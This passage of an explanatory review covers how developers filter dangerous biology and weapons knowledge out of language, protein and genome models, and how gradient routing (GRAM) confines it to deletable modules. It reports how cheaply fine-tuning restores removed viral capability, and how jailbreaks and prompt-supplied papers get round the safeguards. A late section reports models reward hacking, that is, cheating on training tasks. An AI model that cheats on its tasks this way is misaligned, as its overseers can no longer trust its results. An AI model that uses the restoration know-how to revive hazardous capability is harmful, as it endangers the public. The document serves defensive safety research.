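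Filtering lowered the model's accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Anthropic calls this a 33 per cent reduction because the model's margin above the 25 per cent expected from guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores for general knowledge, programming, prose, and harmless chemistry and biology did not fall significantly.

The reduction is modest. By the same calculation, O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter removed 67 per cent, although the two teams used different questions and models. Anthropic could have chosen a stricter threshold, but stricter ones began to reduce the model's knowledge of harmless chemistry and biology. The unfiltered model also scored so close to chance that it had little weapons knowledge to remove.

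It can be hard to choose a filter in advance. Anthropic had no real documents with reliable labels, so it tested its classifiers on documents that a language model had written. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written rules, performed best but was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so Anthropic used a smaller classifier for the first pass and tried Claude as a second check on the documents it flagged. But models trained on data filtered this way scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suggest that this happened because real web pages differ too much from the artificial test documents.

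They did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the lost knowledge or whether a model could use that knowledge if a prompt supplied it. They named both as questions for later research.

### When a document or a search tool supplies the knowledge

Filtering keeps dangerous knowledge out of a model's memory, but the model can still use that knowledge when it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of dangerous biology papers. The closed-book version gave the model only the question, while the open-book version also included the abstract, which contained the answer. Models trained on filtered data did well on the open-book version.

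Filtering the training data probably cannot, by itself, stop a model from learning about a dangerous subject after training. A model that can summarise an unfamiliar contract can also summarise an unfamiliar virology paper, since both tasks depend on general skill in reading. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of safety research, warns that a model trained without a dangerous ability may still acquire it through external tools such as online search.

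How much this matters depends on what the user could do without the model. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a search tool can find the dangerous information, a person can use the same tool directly, so the model adds little. That seems right for looking up a single fact, but it is less convincing for a model that can read a hundred papers, combine their findings and explain why an experiment failed. The open-book test doesn't measure this kind of work, because each question needed only one abstract.

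Filtering therefore protects best when the dangerous knowledge is hard to find or a novice would not know to look for it, and least when someone already has the right papers and needs help understanding them.

Other safeguards can partly make up for the weaknesses of data filtering. Filtered models that had also undergone circuit breaking resisted answering even when given the abstract. But every combination of defences failed when O'Brien and colleagues first fine-tuned the models and then supplied the abstracts, both of which anyone can do with a downloaded open-weight model.

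A company that hosts its own model has an advantage because it can restrict the search tool and check what the model writes. Rathi and Radford add that a model without the knowledge has to work through the subject at length in its written reasoning, which gives a classifier more to detect.

### Why facts are easier to filter than skills or dispositions

A precise fact, such as which mutations let a particular virus spread through the air, may appear in only a few documents. If a filter removes those documents, the model cannot easily work out the fact from the rest of its training data. Skills are harder to filter out because they draw on far more material. Claude Opus 5 gained much of its hacking skill from ordinary programming, so a filter that removed everything useful for hacking would also have to remove a great deal of programming material.

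Dispositions are even harder to remove by filtering training data. A model needs no special information to be insulting, only everyday words. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another team had trained on web text from which toxic and other harmful material had been removed. These models did not consistently resist retraining better than models trained on unfiltered text. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that filtering works for knowledge that depends on a small set of documents but not for general tendencies.

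Image generators provide some evidence that filtering training data does not fully remove a capability. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that models still produced some unsafe images after training on data in which a filter had found none. Replacing artificial training images with real ones raised the share of unsafe outputs to 23.1 per cent, and later fine-tuning on only safe images also increased it in every case. An image generator can presumably combine harmless elements into an unsafe picture.

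### Whether a model must know a harm to refuse it

Some researchers worry that a model ignorant of a dangerous subject will be harder to control, because it cannot recognise what it should refuse. The main evidence comes from toxic language. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion weights each on different selections of text. Removing more toxic text made the models write less of it, but also made them worse at identifying it. The models that identified it best had trained on data from which the researchers had removed the documents lowest in toxicity.

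In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) deliberately added toxic posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive language, to clean web text and trained models with about a billion weights on the mixture. They then used activation steering to shift the models' activations away from a direction associated with toxicity during text generation.

Before steering, the model trained on data containing 10 per cent 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model, scoring 49.5 out of 100 against 41.4. After weak steering, its score fell to 16.3 and the clean model's to 36.3. Li and colleagues explain that a model trained on few examples of toxicity represents it in a way that overlaps with unrelated ideas, so steering cannot target it precisely. More examples make the representation of toxicity more distinct. The benefit began to shrink when 4chan text made up more than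 10 per cent of the data.

Attacks using 200 harmful prompts succeeded 46 per cent of the time against the strongly steered model trained on clean data, and 38.5 per cent of the time against the one whose training data included 4chan text. This result is weaker, since a difference of that size could easily be chance.

Rathi and Radford found the opposite for knowledge. They trained their filtered models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. The model with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. They attribute this to the model only having to tell unfamiliar words from familiar ones. Toxic text mostly uses familiar words, so recognising it requires understanding what they mean in context.

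The findings are compatible because they concern different things. Longpre and colleagues tested whether models could recognise toxicity, not whether they would refuse a request. Neither toxicity study removed a body of factual knowledge, so Rathi and Radford's experiment is the closer comparison for dangerous science.

But the model with document filtering generalised badly and refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. O'Brien and colleagues and Anthropic both used document filtering. Filtered models were also poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A developer could probably train such a model to refuse all medical questions, but not to refuse questions about viruses while still answering questions about strokes.

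A failed refusal is less serious when the model doesn't know the answer. After a successful jailbreak, an unfiltered model may give correct instructions, while a filtered one is more likely to produce nonsense. If the user supplies a document containing the missing information, safety again depends on recognising dangerous requests, though a company that hosts the model can use a classifier for this.

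### What filtering costs

The most obvious loss is in neighbouring subjects. Glarou and Jaggi measured how much filtering lowered the probability their models gave to correct exam answers. In their largest model, document filtering did about a third as much damage to biology as to medicine, and the ratio was about the same for token filtering. More distant subjects were barely affected. O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list includes "inactivated vaccine" and "virological surveillance", so a filter like theirs also removes text that public health workers would want a model to be trained on.

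Honest users may not notice that a filtered model lacks knowledge of a subject. Without refusal training, the model answers anyway, and Rathi and Radford's models sometimes gave fluent health advice that was completely false. Developers would need to train a filtered model to say that it cannot help.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists high costs, filtering errors and damage to data quality as obstacles to large-scale filtering. The cost of running a filter seems the least serious of these, given O'Brien and colleagues' figure of under 1 per cent. Errors may become a bigger problem for the most advanced models. Rathi and Radford labelled their data with models far more capable than the ones they were training, but a developer training the world's most capable model has no stronger model to label its data.

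Filtering also gives everyone the same model, so a vetted virologist works with the same gaps in its knowledge as an anonymous stranger. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users access to a database of the missing material. This would make use of the filtered model's ability to work with material supplied in its prompt, which is otherwise a weakness of filtering.

Rathi and Radford propose training a separate copy of the model on the omitted subject and giving trusted users access to it. They expect this training to be fairly efficient for a developer but still quite expensive for an attacker. With an open-weight model, however, the attacker would do much the same training as the developer, so the attacker's extra expense would come mainly from obtaining the data and computing power.

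A developer has to choose which subjects to leave out before pretraining begins, whereas it can adjust a classifier at any time. If it discovers a gap in its filter after pretraining, it has to repeat pretraining or fall back on unlearning and classifiers. Removing too much is easier to correct, because the developer can fine-tune the model on the missing text. This is a reason to leave a subject out at first when it is unclear whether the subject is dangerous, especially if the model will be open-weight.

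## Leaving viruses out of protein and genome models

Data filtering is also the usual safeguard for AI models of proteins and DNA. These models could help scientists design vaccines, but they might also help someone make a virus more dangerous. Some developers have therefore trained them without data on viruses that could harm people.

### How the models differ from chatbots

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds. Biologists can write a protein as a string of letters, with one letter for each amino acid. A protein language model learns from millions of these strings. During training, an algorithm hides some of the letters and adjusts the model's weights so that the model predicts them better. A genome language model learns in a similar way from DNA sequences, which are written with four letters.

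Evolution tends to remove changes that break a protein, so a model that predicts the letters of a protein's sequence well also learns which changes leave the protein working. Scientists use such models to predict the effects of mutations, work out the shapes of proteins and design new proteins.

Users usually give a protein or genome model a sequence and get back a score or another sequence, so there is no conversation in which the model could refuse a request. These models are also much smaller than the leading chatbots, which makes them easier to train, share and alter, and developers usually publish the weights.

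The research institute Biohub restricts keywords and sequences for controlled pathogens and toxins on its own website, according to *ESMC 6B*, its documentation for a recent protein model. But it has also published the model's weights without those restrictions.

### Evo 2 and ESM3-open

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, developed the genome model Evo 2 with Stanford University, the chipmaker NVIDIA and others. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained it on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA and describe the work in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. The largest version has 40 billion weights, and the developers published the weights, the code and the training data.

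The model's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi) out of the training data, but kept those of viruses that infect bacteria. They wanted to avoid spreading the ability to manipulate and design viruses that cause human disease.

Evo 2 predicts the DNA of the excluded viruses poorly. Its scores for mutations in the proteins of human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements, and when testers tried to make it produce such proteins, the results were effectively random. But the developers did not train a second Evo 2 with these viruses included, so it is unclear how much of the weakness comes from leaving them out. They warned that further training might get round the exclusion. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, later restored some of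 the missing capability by fine-tuning Evo 2.

The company EvolutionaryScale combined removal with restricted access. It offered its protein model ESM3 online in three sizes, the largest with 98 billion weights, but published the weights of only a small version, ESM3-open. According to the developer's summary of that version, *esm3-sm-open-v1*, the company removed data related to viruses and some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Users can prompt ESM3 with keywords that describe what a protein should do, and the company removed potentially harmful ones.

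For comparison, the company trained a model of the same size on unfiltered data. It measured the correlation between each model's ranking of mutations and laboratory results, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Filtering lowered the correlation from 0.28 to 0.17 for viral proteins, but only from 0.46 to 0.45 for other proteins. A simple table of common amino acid substitutions scores about 0.17.

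### Training ESM-2 with and without viruses

Maiwald and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and elsewhere, tested how the effect of filtering changes with model size and how hard filtering is to reverse. They trained 23 models from scratch, with 8 million to 3 billion weights, using the design of ESM-2, a widely used family of protein models. They trained some on the full dataset of about 50 million proteins and the others on versions with one of four filters applied. Each filter removed everything the narrower ones did.

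| What the filter removed | Proteins removed | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Virus families that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viruses, and similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

The researchers gave the models three tests:

- Filling in a hidden amino acid. The error is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct one.
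- Predicting the effect of a mutation. The score is log p(new) − log p(original), the model's preference for the new amino acid over the original one. The researchers compared these scores with 217 sets of laboratory measurements, 31 of them on viral proteins.
- Predicting contacts, meaning which amino acids touch when the protein folds, although they are far apart on the chain.

The next table shows how removing all viruses changed the results on viral proteins.

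| Weights in the model | Rise in error | Change in mutation correlation | Change in contact accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 | no material fall |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 | no material fall |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 | −1.6 points |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 | −1.7 points |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 | −2.8 points |

A rise of 0.173 means the probability the model gives to the correct amino acid typically falls by about 16 per cent. The changes in mutation correlation for the three smallest models could easily be due to chance.

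Filtering barely harmed predictions about other proteins. The error changed by at most 0.008 and the mutation correlation by less than 0.009. Contact predictions improved slightly in the two largest models.

Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins more in larger models because the unfiltered models improved faster with size. Between the smallest and the largest model, the unfiltered version's mutation correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 and the filtered version's by 0.071. On other proteins, both rose by about 0.23.

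The gap in error also widened throughout training. Maiwald and colleagues trained their models for less than a third as many steps as the original ESM-2, so a full training run would probably have shown a larger effect.

### Most of the loss in one virus family

Among families with at least 20 proteins in the test, the retrovirus family, which includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5 per cent of the added error in the largest model trained without viruses. In the mutation test, the correlation for retroviruses fell by 0.34. Only six of the 31 viral datasets concerned retroviruses, but they accounted for more than half of the average fall.

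The filter had much less effect on some of the viruses that worry governments most. In the model with 650 million weights, it raised the error by 0.361 for human viruses that are not on official lists of dangerous pathogens, by 0.070 for those that are, and by 0.008 for influenza A.

Filtering had the largest effect on retroviruses, probably because the unfiltered models were best at predicting them. Filtering cannot remove knowledge that a model would not have gained anyway. ESM-2 is weaker on viral proteins than other protein models are, so filtering might have a larger effect on influenza in a model that would otherwise predict it well.

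### Under $80 to restore the ability

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing viral proteins until their average scores matched those of the unfiltered models. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, an AI chip that rents for about $4 an hour, for a total of $47 to $79. Restoring only the ability to predict mutations took about a third as much computing.

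At the same prices, restoring the 650-million-weight model cost about $14, and the 150-million-weight model about $1. Larger models cost more partly because they need more computing for each piece of data, about four times as much at 3 billion weights as at 650 million. They also start further behind their unfiltered counterparts. Among the models up to 650 million weights, the larger ones learned faster, but not by enough to make up for the wider gap, so they needed more data too. The measurements at 3 billion weights are too coarse to show whether that trend continued.

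Fine-tuning costs little because the model has already learned how proteins in general work and has to learn only about viruses. Fine-tuning used at most 0.4 per cent as much data as pretraining. Pretraining the largest model from scratch would cost roughly $19,000 at the same prices.

Measured against a model that never had the ability, filtering removes it completely, because a filtered model never learned it. The ability can be restored with little training because a small model needs little training to learn about viral proteins in the first place.

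Maiwald and colleagues think the cost of restoration could become a real obstacle for much larger models. If the cost rose in proportion to size, restoring a model with 98 billion weights would cost about $1,500 to $2,600. The cost rose faster than that between some of the smaller models, so the true figure could be higher, but it would have to be many times higher to stop a well-funded group.

An attacker also needs the viral data and the skill to fine-tune a model. The estimate leaves out the cost of finding and preparing the data, which is reasonable for proteins because most of the relevant sequences are public. The skill may become easier to obtain as general-purpose AI agents improve. RAND, a US research organisation, has tested whether such agents can choose suitable biology tools and use them for basic operations, with ESM3 as one example.

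An attacker with a fully restored model would still have to make a virus in a laboratory and find out whether the model's predictions were right. The three tests measure how well a model predicts viral proteins, and no benchmark yet shows how much danger a given score represents.

### Agreement and disagreement with language models

Filtering had broadly similar effects on protein models and language models. In both, it mainly reduced performance on the subject filtered out, the reduction was greater in larger models, and reversing it cost less than $100.

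Larger protein models needed more relearning data to catch up, as a share of their pretraining data, whereas Rathi and Radford found that this share fell in larger language models. This may partly be because Rathi and Radford gave their larger models more text in pretraining, so the same amount of fine-tuning was a smaller share of it. The protein models all had the same amount of pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues also trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so chance differences between training runs may have affected the trend.

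Protein models may share another weakness with language models, which can use dangerous information that a user puts in the prompt. Some protein models look up related proteins before making a prediction. If these include viral proteins, they may give the model the information that was filtered out of its training data, though the ESM-2 experiments did not test this.

### Limiting access to the data

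Filtering alone is not a durable safeguard, so developers may also have to control access to the models or to the data that would restore the ability. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, with stricter controls at each level.

| Level | Main contents | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Open |
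| 1 | Sequences and structures from viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed, with records of use |
| 2 | Data on how viruses with pandemic potential in animals spread between species and escape detection | Users with verified identities |
| 3 | Data on how human viruses spread, cause disease and resist immunity or treatment | Approval for each use |
| 4 | Data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous | Screening in advance |

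At the two highest levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that holds the data. They would run their programs there and could take away only results that had passed a check. If they trained a model on highly hazardous data, they could not take the weights with them.

An independent board would write the rules, which would apply to private companies as well as government-funded laboratories. Scientists would get decisions by a fixed deadline and could appeal them. The restrictions would lift for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, when sharing data quickly does the most good. Other countries would need similar rules, because data published in one country is available everywhere.

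The proposal covers only newly created data, so it would not have prevented the ESM-2 fine-tuning, which used public sequences. It could achieve more with laboratory measurements, such as which mutations help a virus escape antibodies, because these take money and expertise to produce. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that such measurements contribute most to dangerous abilities. But they acknowledge that several models already predict how well viruses function from sequences alone, which is evidence against that assumption.

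The ESM-2 experiments give the proposal partial support. In models with 650 million weights, removing some virus families from the training data did little harm to predictions about the others, so the models seem to need data on a family to learn about it. But the largest filtered model regained some ability without any viral data. Fine-tuning it on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins closed 63 per cent of its original gap on viral mutations and 33 per cent on a separate set of viral tests. Aaron Maiwald and Oliver Crook worked on both the experiments and the data proposal, so the two papers are not fully independent.

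A developer deciding whether to publish a model has to consider what others could add to it. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a commentary on release decisions, argues that tests before release should allow for plausible gains from additional data. A developer could test for such gains by fine-tuning a private copy on the data it had removed. If that copy is too dangerous to publish, so is the filtered original, at least when the removed data is public. The developer could instead keep the weights on its own servers, as EvolutionaryScale did with its larger models.

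### What vaccine and gene therapy researchers lose

Scientists who develop vaccines and antiviral drugs need to know the shapes of viral proteins. *One protein is all you need* (2024) explains that these shapes are hard to predict because viruses mutate so quickly that databases often contain no close relatives. Black and colleagues warn that limiting what models can do with viruses may hold back the design of vaccine antigens, the parts of a vaccine that train the immune system. This work is most urgent during an epidemic.

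Virus researchers have begun to build their own models. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses* introduces one called LucaVirus and attributes the limited use of the ESM and Evo models in virology to technical and biosafety constraints. If such specialised models become freely available, leaving viruses out of general models will offer less protection.

Gene therapy often uses altered viruses to carry working genes into a patient's cells. The design of these carriers is one of nine categories in Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey of recent systems. Some carriers are derived from retroviruses, the family on which filtering harmed ESM-2 most, so that filter probably hindered gene therapists more than it would have hindered someone who wanted to alter influenza A.

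Filtering leaves at least one useful ability in place. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that ESM3-open's internal activity still differs between viral proteins and those of cellular organisms, even though the model was never trained on viruses. A simple classifier can use this difference to tell them apart, which could help screen for dangerous sequences.

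Researchers can also restore the missing knowledge themselves, for the same small sum an attacker would spend. A laboratory with machine learning experts would lose a few days at most, but one without them might have to keep using a model that performs poorly on the viruses the laboratory studies.

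## Confining knowledge to parts of a model that can be deleted

A developer that filters its training data gets a single model with the same gaps for every user. To offer a limited version to the public and a full one to vetted users, it has to pretrain two models, which is prohibitively expensive for a leading developer. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" for this reason.

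Since 2024, researchers have tried to get both a full and a limited version of a model from a single training run. They train the model on everything, but steer what it learns about a dangerous subject into a small, known set of weights, which they can delete to get the limited version.

### Controlling where a model learns

Ordinary training spreads knowledge through the whole network. For each piece of text, the training algorithm calculates a gradient, which shows how a small change to each weight would affect the model's error, and adjusts all the weights to reduce that error. What a model learns from a virology paper therefore mixes with its knowledge of grammar and general biology, which helps explain why it is so hard to remove by unlearning.

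In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) multiply the gradients during training by a mask that depends on the text. A mask of 0 stops part of the network from learning from that text, and a mask of 1 lets it learn normally. The model still uses the whole network to make its predictions. In a talk also titled *Gradient Routing*, co-author Alex Turner said of unwanted learning, "We let it happen, but we try to control where it happens."

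Cloud and colleagues remove a subject from a model by adding extra neurons (the network's calculating units) to some layers, routing the subject's text to them during training, and then deleting those neurons. In their largest test, on a model with 700 million weights, they routed only 20 words and word fragments related to biology, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine".

Deleting the neurons raised the model's error by 1.69 on hazardous biology papers and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The researchers repaired the model with 32 steps of training on web text, then tried to restore its knowledge of biology by retraining it on two of the papers. Its error ended up 0.03 above the original level on web text and 0.18 above on biology, so the method had removed something specific to biology.

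Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reduced this damage with a version called selective gradient masking. They reserve a small part of every layer for the forbidden subject and sort the training text into three groups:

- Text labelled as the forbidden subject changes only the reserved weights.
- For text labelled as harmless, the reserved weights are off, so the model learns to manage without them.
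- The remaining text, whose label is uncertain or missing, trains the whole model in the ordinary way.

One test of this method used a model with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to be removed. After deletion, the model predicted biology articles worse than a model trained without them, and worse even than one trained without articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment as well. It was also slightly weaker on general subjects, as if it had been trained with about 5 per cent less computation.

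The knowledge was also hard to restore. The model had to be retrained on 92 million tokens of biology text to catch up with an unfiltered model, as many as the strictly filtered model needed. A model treated with the unlearning method RMU needed only 13 million. All the biology articles in the training set came to about 137 million tokens. But the retraining run, which mixed in an equal amount of other text, was only about a twentieth of the size of the training set.

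### How GRAM builds removable modules

Selective masking gives a developer two versions of a model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects that a developer can switch on and off separately. The company AE Studio developed the method, called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), in collaboration with Anthropic.

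Every layer of a language model contains a large block of neurons. GRAM keeps this block as the "core" and adds a small group of extra neurons, called a module, for each dangerous subject. With four subjects, the output is a sum:

output = core(x) + m₁ · module₁(x) + m₂ · module₂(x) + m₃ · module₃(x) + m₄ · module₄(x)

Here x is the input to the layer's neurons, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on.

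When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from this text, but the general weights, meaning the core and everything else outside the modules, are frozen for part of it (about half in the main experiment). Anthropic's summary simplifies this by suggesting that only the module learns.

Training on general text always updates the general weights. A randomly chosen module is also on some of the time, because general weights that have only been trained alone work less well when a module is added. But if a module is always on, the general weights come to depend on it and work badly without it. Turning modules on at a moderate rate avoids both problems.

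After training, the developer deletes a module or leaves it in place. The researchers could also partly activate a module by setting m between 0 and 1. As m increased, the model's ability in the module's subject rose smoothly, and its performance on general text stayed the same.

### Sixteen versions from one training run

Roland and colleagues used four subjects in their main experiment: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a less common programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Each module can be on or off, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible versions. A developer might use them like this:

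| User | Virology | Cybersecurity | Nuclear physics | Lisp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | off | off | off | off |
| Vaccine laboratory | on | off | off | off |
| Security team at a nuclear plant | off | on | on | off |
| Developer's own safety testers | on | on | on | on |

Making all 16 versions by filtering would take 16 training runs, while GRAM takes one, which uses about as much computing as training an ordinary model. The published results cover only six of the 16: the version with no modules, the four with one module and the version with all four. They include the vaccine laboratory's version but not the nuclear plant's.

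### Children's stories

Roland and colleagues score a model by its compute ratio. Suppose an ordinary model trains on all the data for 50,000 steps. If a limited model predicts virology text only as well as the ordinary one did after 25,000 steps, its compute ratio for virology is 0.5:

compute ratio = s(loss of the limited model) / s(loss of the ordinary model)

where s(loss) is the number of steps the ordinary model took to reach that loss. A score of 1 means that the two models are equally good.

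Virology papers are mostly ordinary English and general science, so even a model that has never seen one can predict much of the text. Removing virology from a model therefore does not bring its score down to 0, and the score should be compared with that of a model trained on data with virology filtered out.

The first experiment used a very small model, with 26 million weights, and two million computer-written children's stories, each tagged with one of 48 topics. Four of the topics got their own modules. GRAM scored 0.95 on topics whose module was on and 0.77 on removed topics, compared with 0.96 and 0.78 for filtering.

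In one example, a boy called Samuel hears a strange whirring outside his home before dawn. The model continued the story with a small, glowing alien when the module for alien encounters was on, and with Samuel seeing tiny silver robots working in the fields when it was off.

Some topics were much easier to remove than others. With every module off, the model scored 0.61 on stories about deadlines but 0.90 on stories about bygone eras. Filtering gave almost the same scores, so GRAM did not cause the difference. The other stories probably taught the model most of what it needed to write about the past.

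The results on the stories also show why the researchers freeze the general weights only part of the time. Always freezing them gave scores of 0.69 on removed topics and 0.88 on kept topics, while never freezing them gave 0.89 and 1.04. Freezing therefore separates the topics better but leaves the model worse at the ones a trusted user is supposed to get.

### Four dual-use subjects

The second experiment used a model with 800 million weights. It trained on 16 billion tokens of web pages, computer code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens on each of the four dual-use subjects. Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with three alternatives:

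- Filtering, with a separate model for each version.
- LoRA, which starts with a filtered model, freezes it and trains a small add-on for each subject.
- MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the removed subjects.

Every model was then retrained on about half a million tokens from each removed subject. The table shows average compute ratios for five versions of each model.

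| Method | General text | Kept subjects | Removed subjects | Removed subjects after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| LoRA | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

Unlearning looked best before retraining, but retraining restored most of the lost ability. Shone and Dunlap (2026) similarly found, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, that most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. Before retraining, GRAM's results were close to those of filtering, but the ability it removed was somewhat easier to restore.

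LoRA did slightly better than GRAM on everything except general text, and it is simpler, because the developer adds the dangerous subjects to a finished model instead of changing how pretraining works. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment suited LoRA, since there was little dual-use text to learn. GRAM did better when they switched on all four modules at once, a combination not used in its training. It scored 0.95 on virology and 0.90 on general text, while LoRA scored 0.78 and 0.76. Combining modules did lower GRAM's scores, which had been 0.98 and 0.96 with only the virology module on.

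The averages also hide large differences between subjects. With only the virology module on, GRAM scored 0.07 on Lisp, 0.65 on nuclear physics and 0.76 on cybersecurity. A programming language has its own vocabulary and rules, so it can be removed almost completely. The cybersecurity papers included general work on networks and operating systems, much of which the model could learn from ordinary code and computing papers. LoRA scored a similar 0.72 on cybersecurity, although its base model had never trained on the cybersecurity papers.

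### From 50 million to 5 billion weights

In the third experiment, the researchers trained models of seven sizes and increased the training data in proportion to model size. They kept virology and removed the other three subjects.

| Weights | Removed, filtering | Removed, GRAM | After retraining, filtering | After retraining, GRAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.67 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
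| 100 million | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 200 million | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 400 million | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| 800 million | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 2 billion | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 5 billion | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

GRAM stayed close to filtering at every model size, and both removed more as the models grew. This is the best evidence that GRAM is a substitute for filtering, though the two largest sizes had only one training run each.

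The retraining results are less encouraging than they look, because the researchers retrained every model on the same half a million tokens per subject. That was about a fifth of the text the smallest ordinary model had originally trained on for each subject, but only about 0.2 per cent for the largest. This difference alone would have made larger models seem more resistant to retraining. Roland and colleagues say that the test represents an attacker with limited means and that a larger effort would recover more. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models on more than a hundred times as much text.

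The compute ratio is also a relative measure. Roland and colleagues point out that the larger limited models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. They fell further behind ordinary models of the same size because those models had improved a great deal. What an attacker can do with a limited model depends on its absolute ability, so a falling ratio does not mean that larger limited models are less dangerous.

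### Text that the labels miss

Filtering and routing both depend on labels that mark which text is dangerous, and a filtered model learns from everything the labels miss.

Routing may work better when some data is unlabelled, because of an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Suppose a virology module has already learned from thousands of labelled papers, and the model is then trained on an unlabelled one with all its modules on. The module already helps predict the paper's words, which leaves less error for the general weights to correct. Most of the new learning goes into the module too.

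Cloud and colleagues saw something similar when they confined a model's learning about the word "California" to a single number in its activations. That number also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although the researchers had not confined learning about those words to it.

Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge leaks into the parts of a model that are kept. They trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to be removed, and left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model retained about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7 per cent of the unlabelled amount. Filtering out the labelled Spanish before training would have left the model to learn from all 144 million unlabelled tokens. Larger models leaked less, but the largest had only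 64 million weights.

Roland and colleagues tried a harder case by removing the labels from half of all their training data. GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for filtering. After a small amount of retraining, GRAM rose to 0.76 and filtering stayed at 0.85. GRAM lost nearly two-thirds of its advantage, so much of the unlabelled knowledge was probably easy to recover from the general weights.

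In these two experiments the researchers chose the unlabelled text at random, so each module still saw labelled examples of every kind of text. Real classifiers tend to miss particular kinds, such as papers that use unfamiliar terms, and a module might not absorb text unlike anything it has learned.

Some evidence about such blind spots comes from work on cheating. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) confined what a model learned from detected cheating to an add-on, then removed the add-on. This could also prevent kinds of cheating that their monitors could not detect. The technical paper, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), describes experiments on models with up to 32 billion weights, the largest use of gradient routing so far. But the researchers removed a tendency to cheat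 rather than a body of knowledge, and they used simple monitors.

Filtering can also work with poor labels if the developer sets a stricter threshold. Rathi and Radford found that, given enough pretraining, even a low-quality classifier can filter effectively this way, but it removes more harmless text. Routing is most attractive when the developer needs to keep that text.

### What nobody has tested yet

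GRAM has not been used in any of Anthropic's production models, and the company says it is "not sure it ever will be". The largest GRAM model has 5 billion weights, far fewer than a leading model. Roland and colleagues expect that using the method in production would take significant effort and add complexity.

They also tested their models only right after pretraining. Later fine-tuning could weaken the separation between the modules and the core. For example, if a company fine-tuned the model to discuss biology well, some of the virology knowledge might move into the core.

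All three experiments measure how well a model predicts the next token. Better prediction usually goes with better performance on real tasks, but we can't tell from a compute ratio of 0.42 whether a model can help someone grow a virus. The models were too small for a useful test of that.

The most serious limit is that when a dangerous skill consists mostly of general knowledge, a developer cannot put it in a module without putting that knowledge there too. Cloud and colleagues hope that routing could isolate a narrower part of a subject than filtering can, but they accept that removing a skill may unavoidably harm whatever is entangled with it. The score of 0.76 on cybersecurity suggests that GRAM would do little to remove hacking skill that comes from ordinary programming.

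Like a filtered model, a limited model can still read about the removed subject in a prompt. In an online discussion of the work by Roland and colleagues, the reply to this objection was that an attacker would have to supply large amounts of virology text, and that a company could monitor for this.

### Guarding the full version

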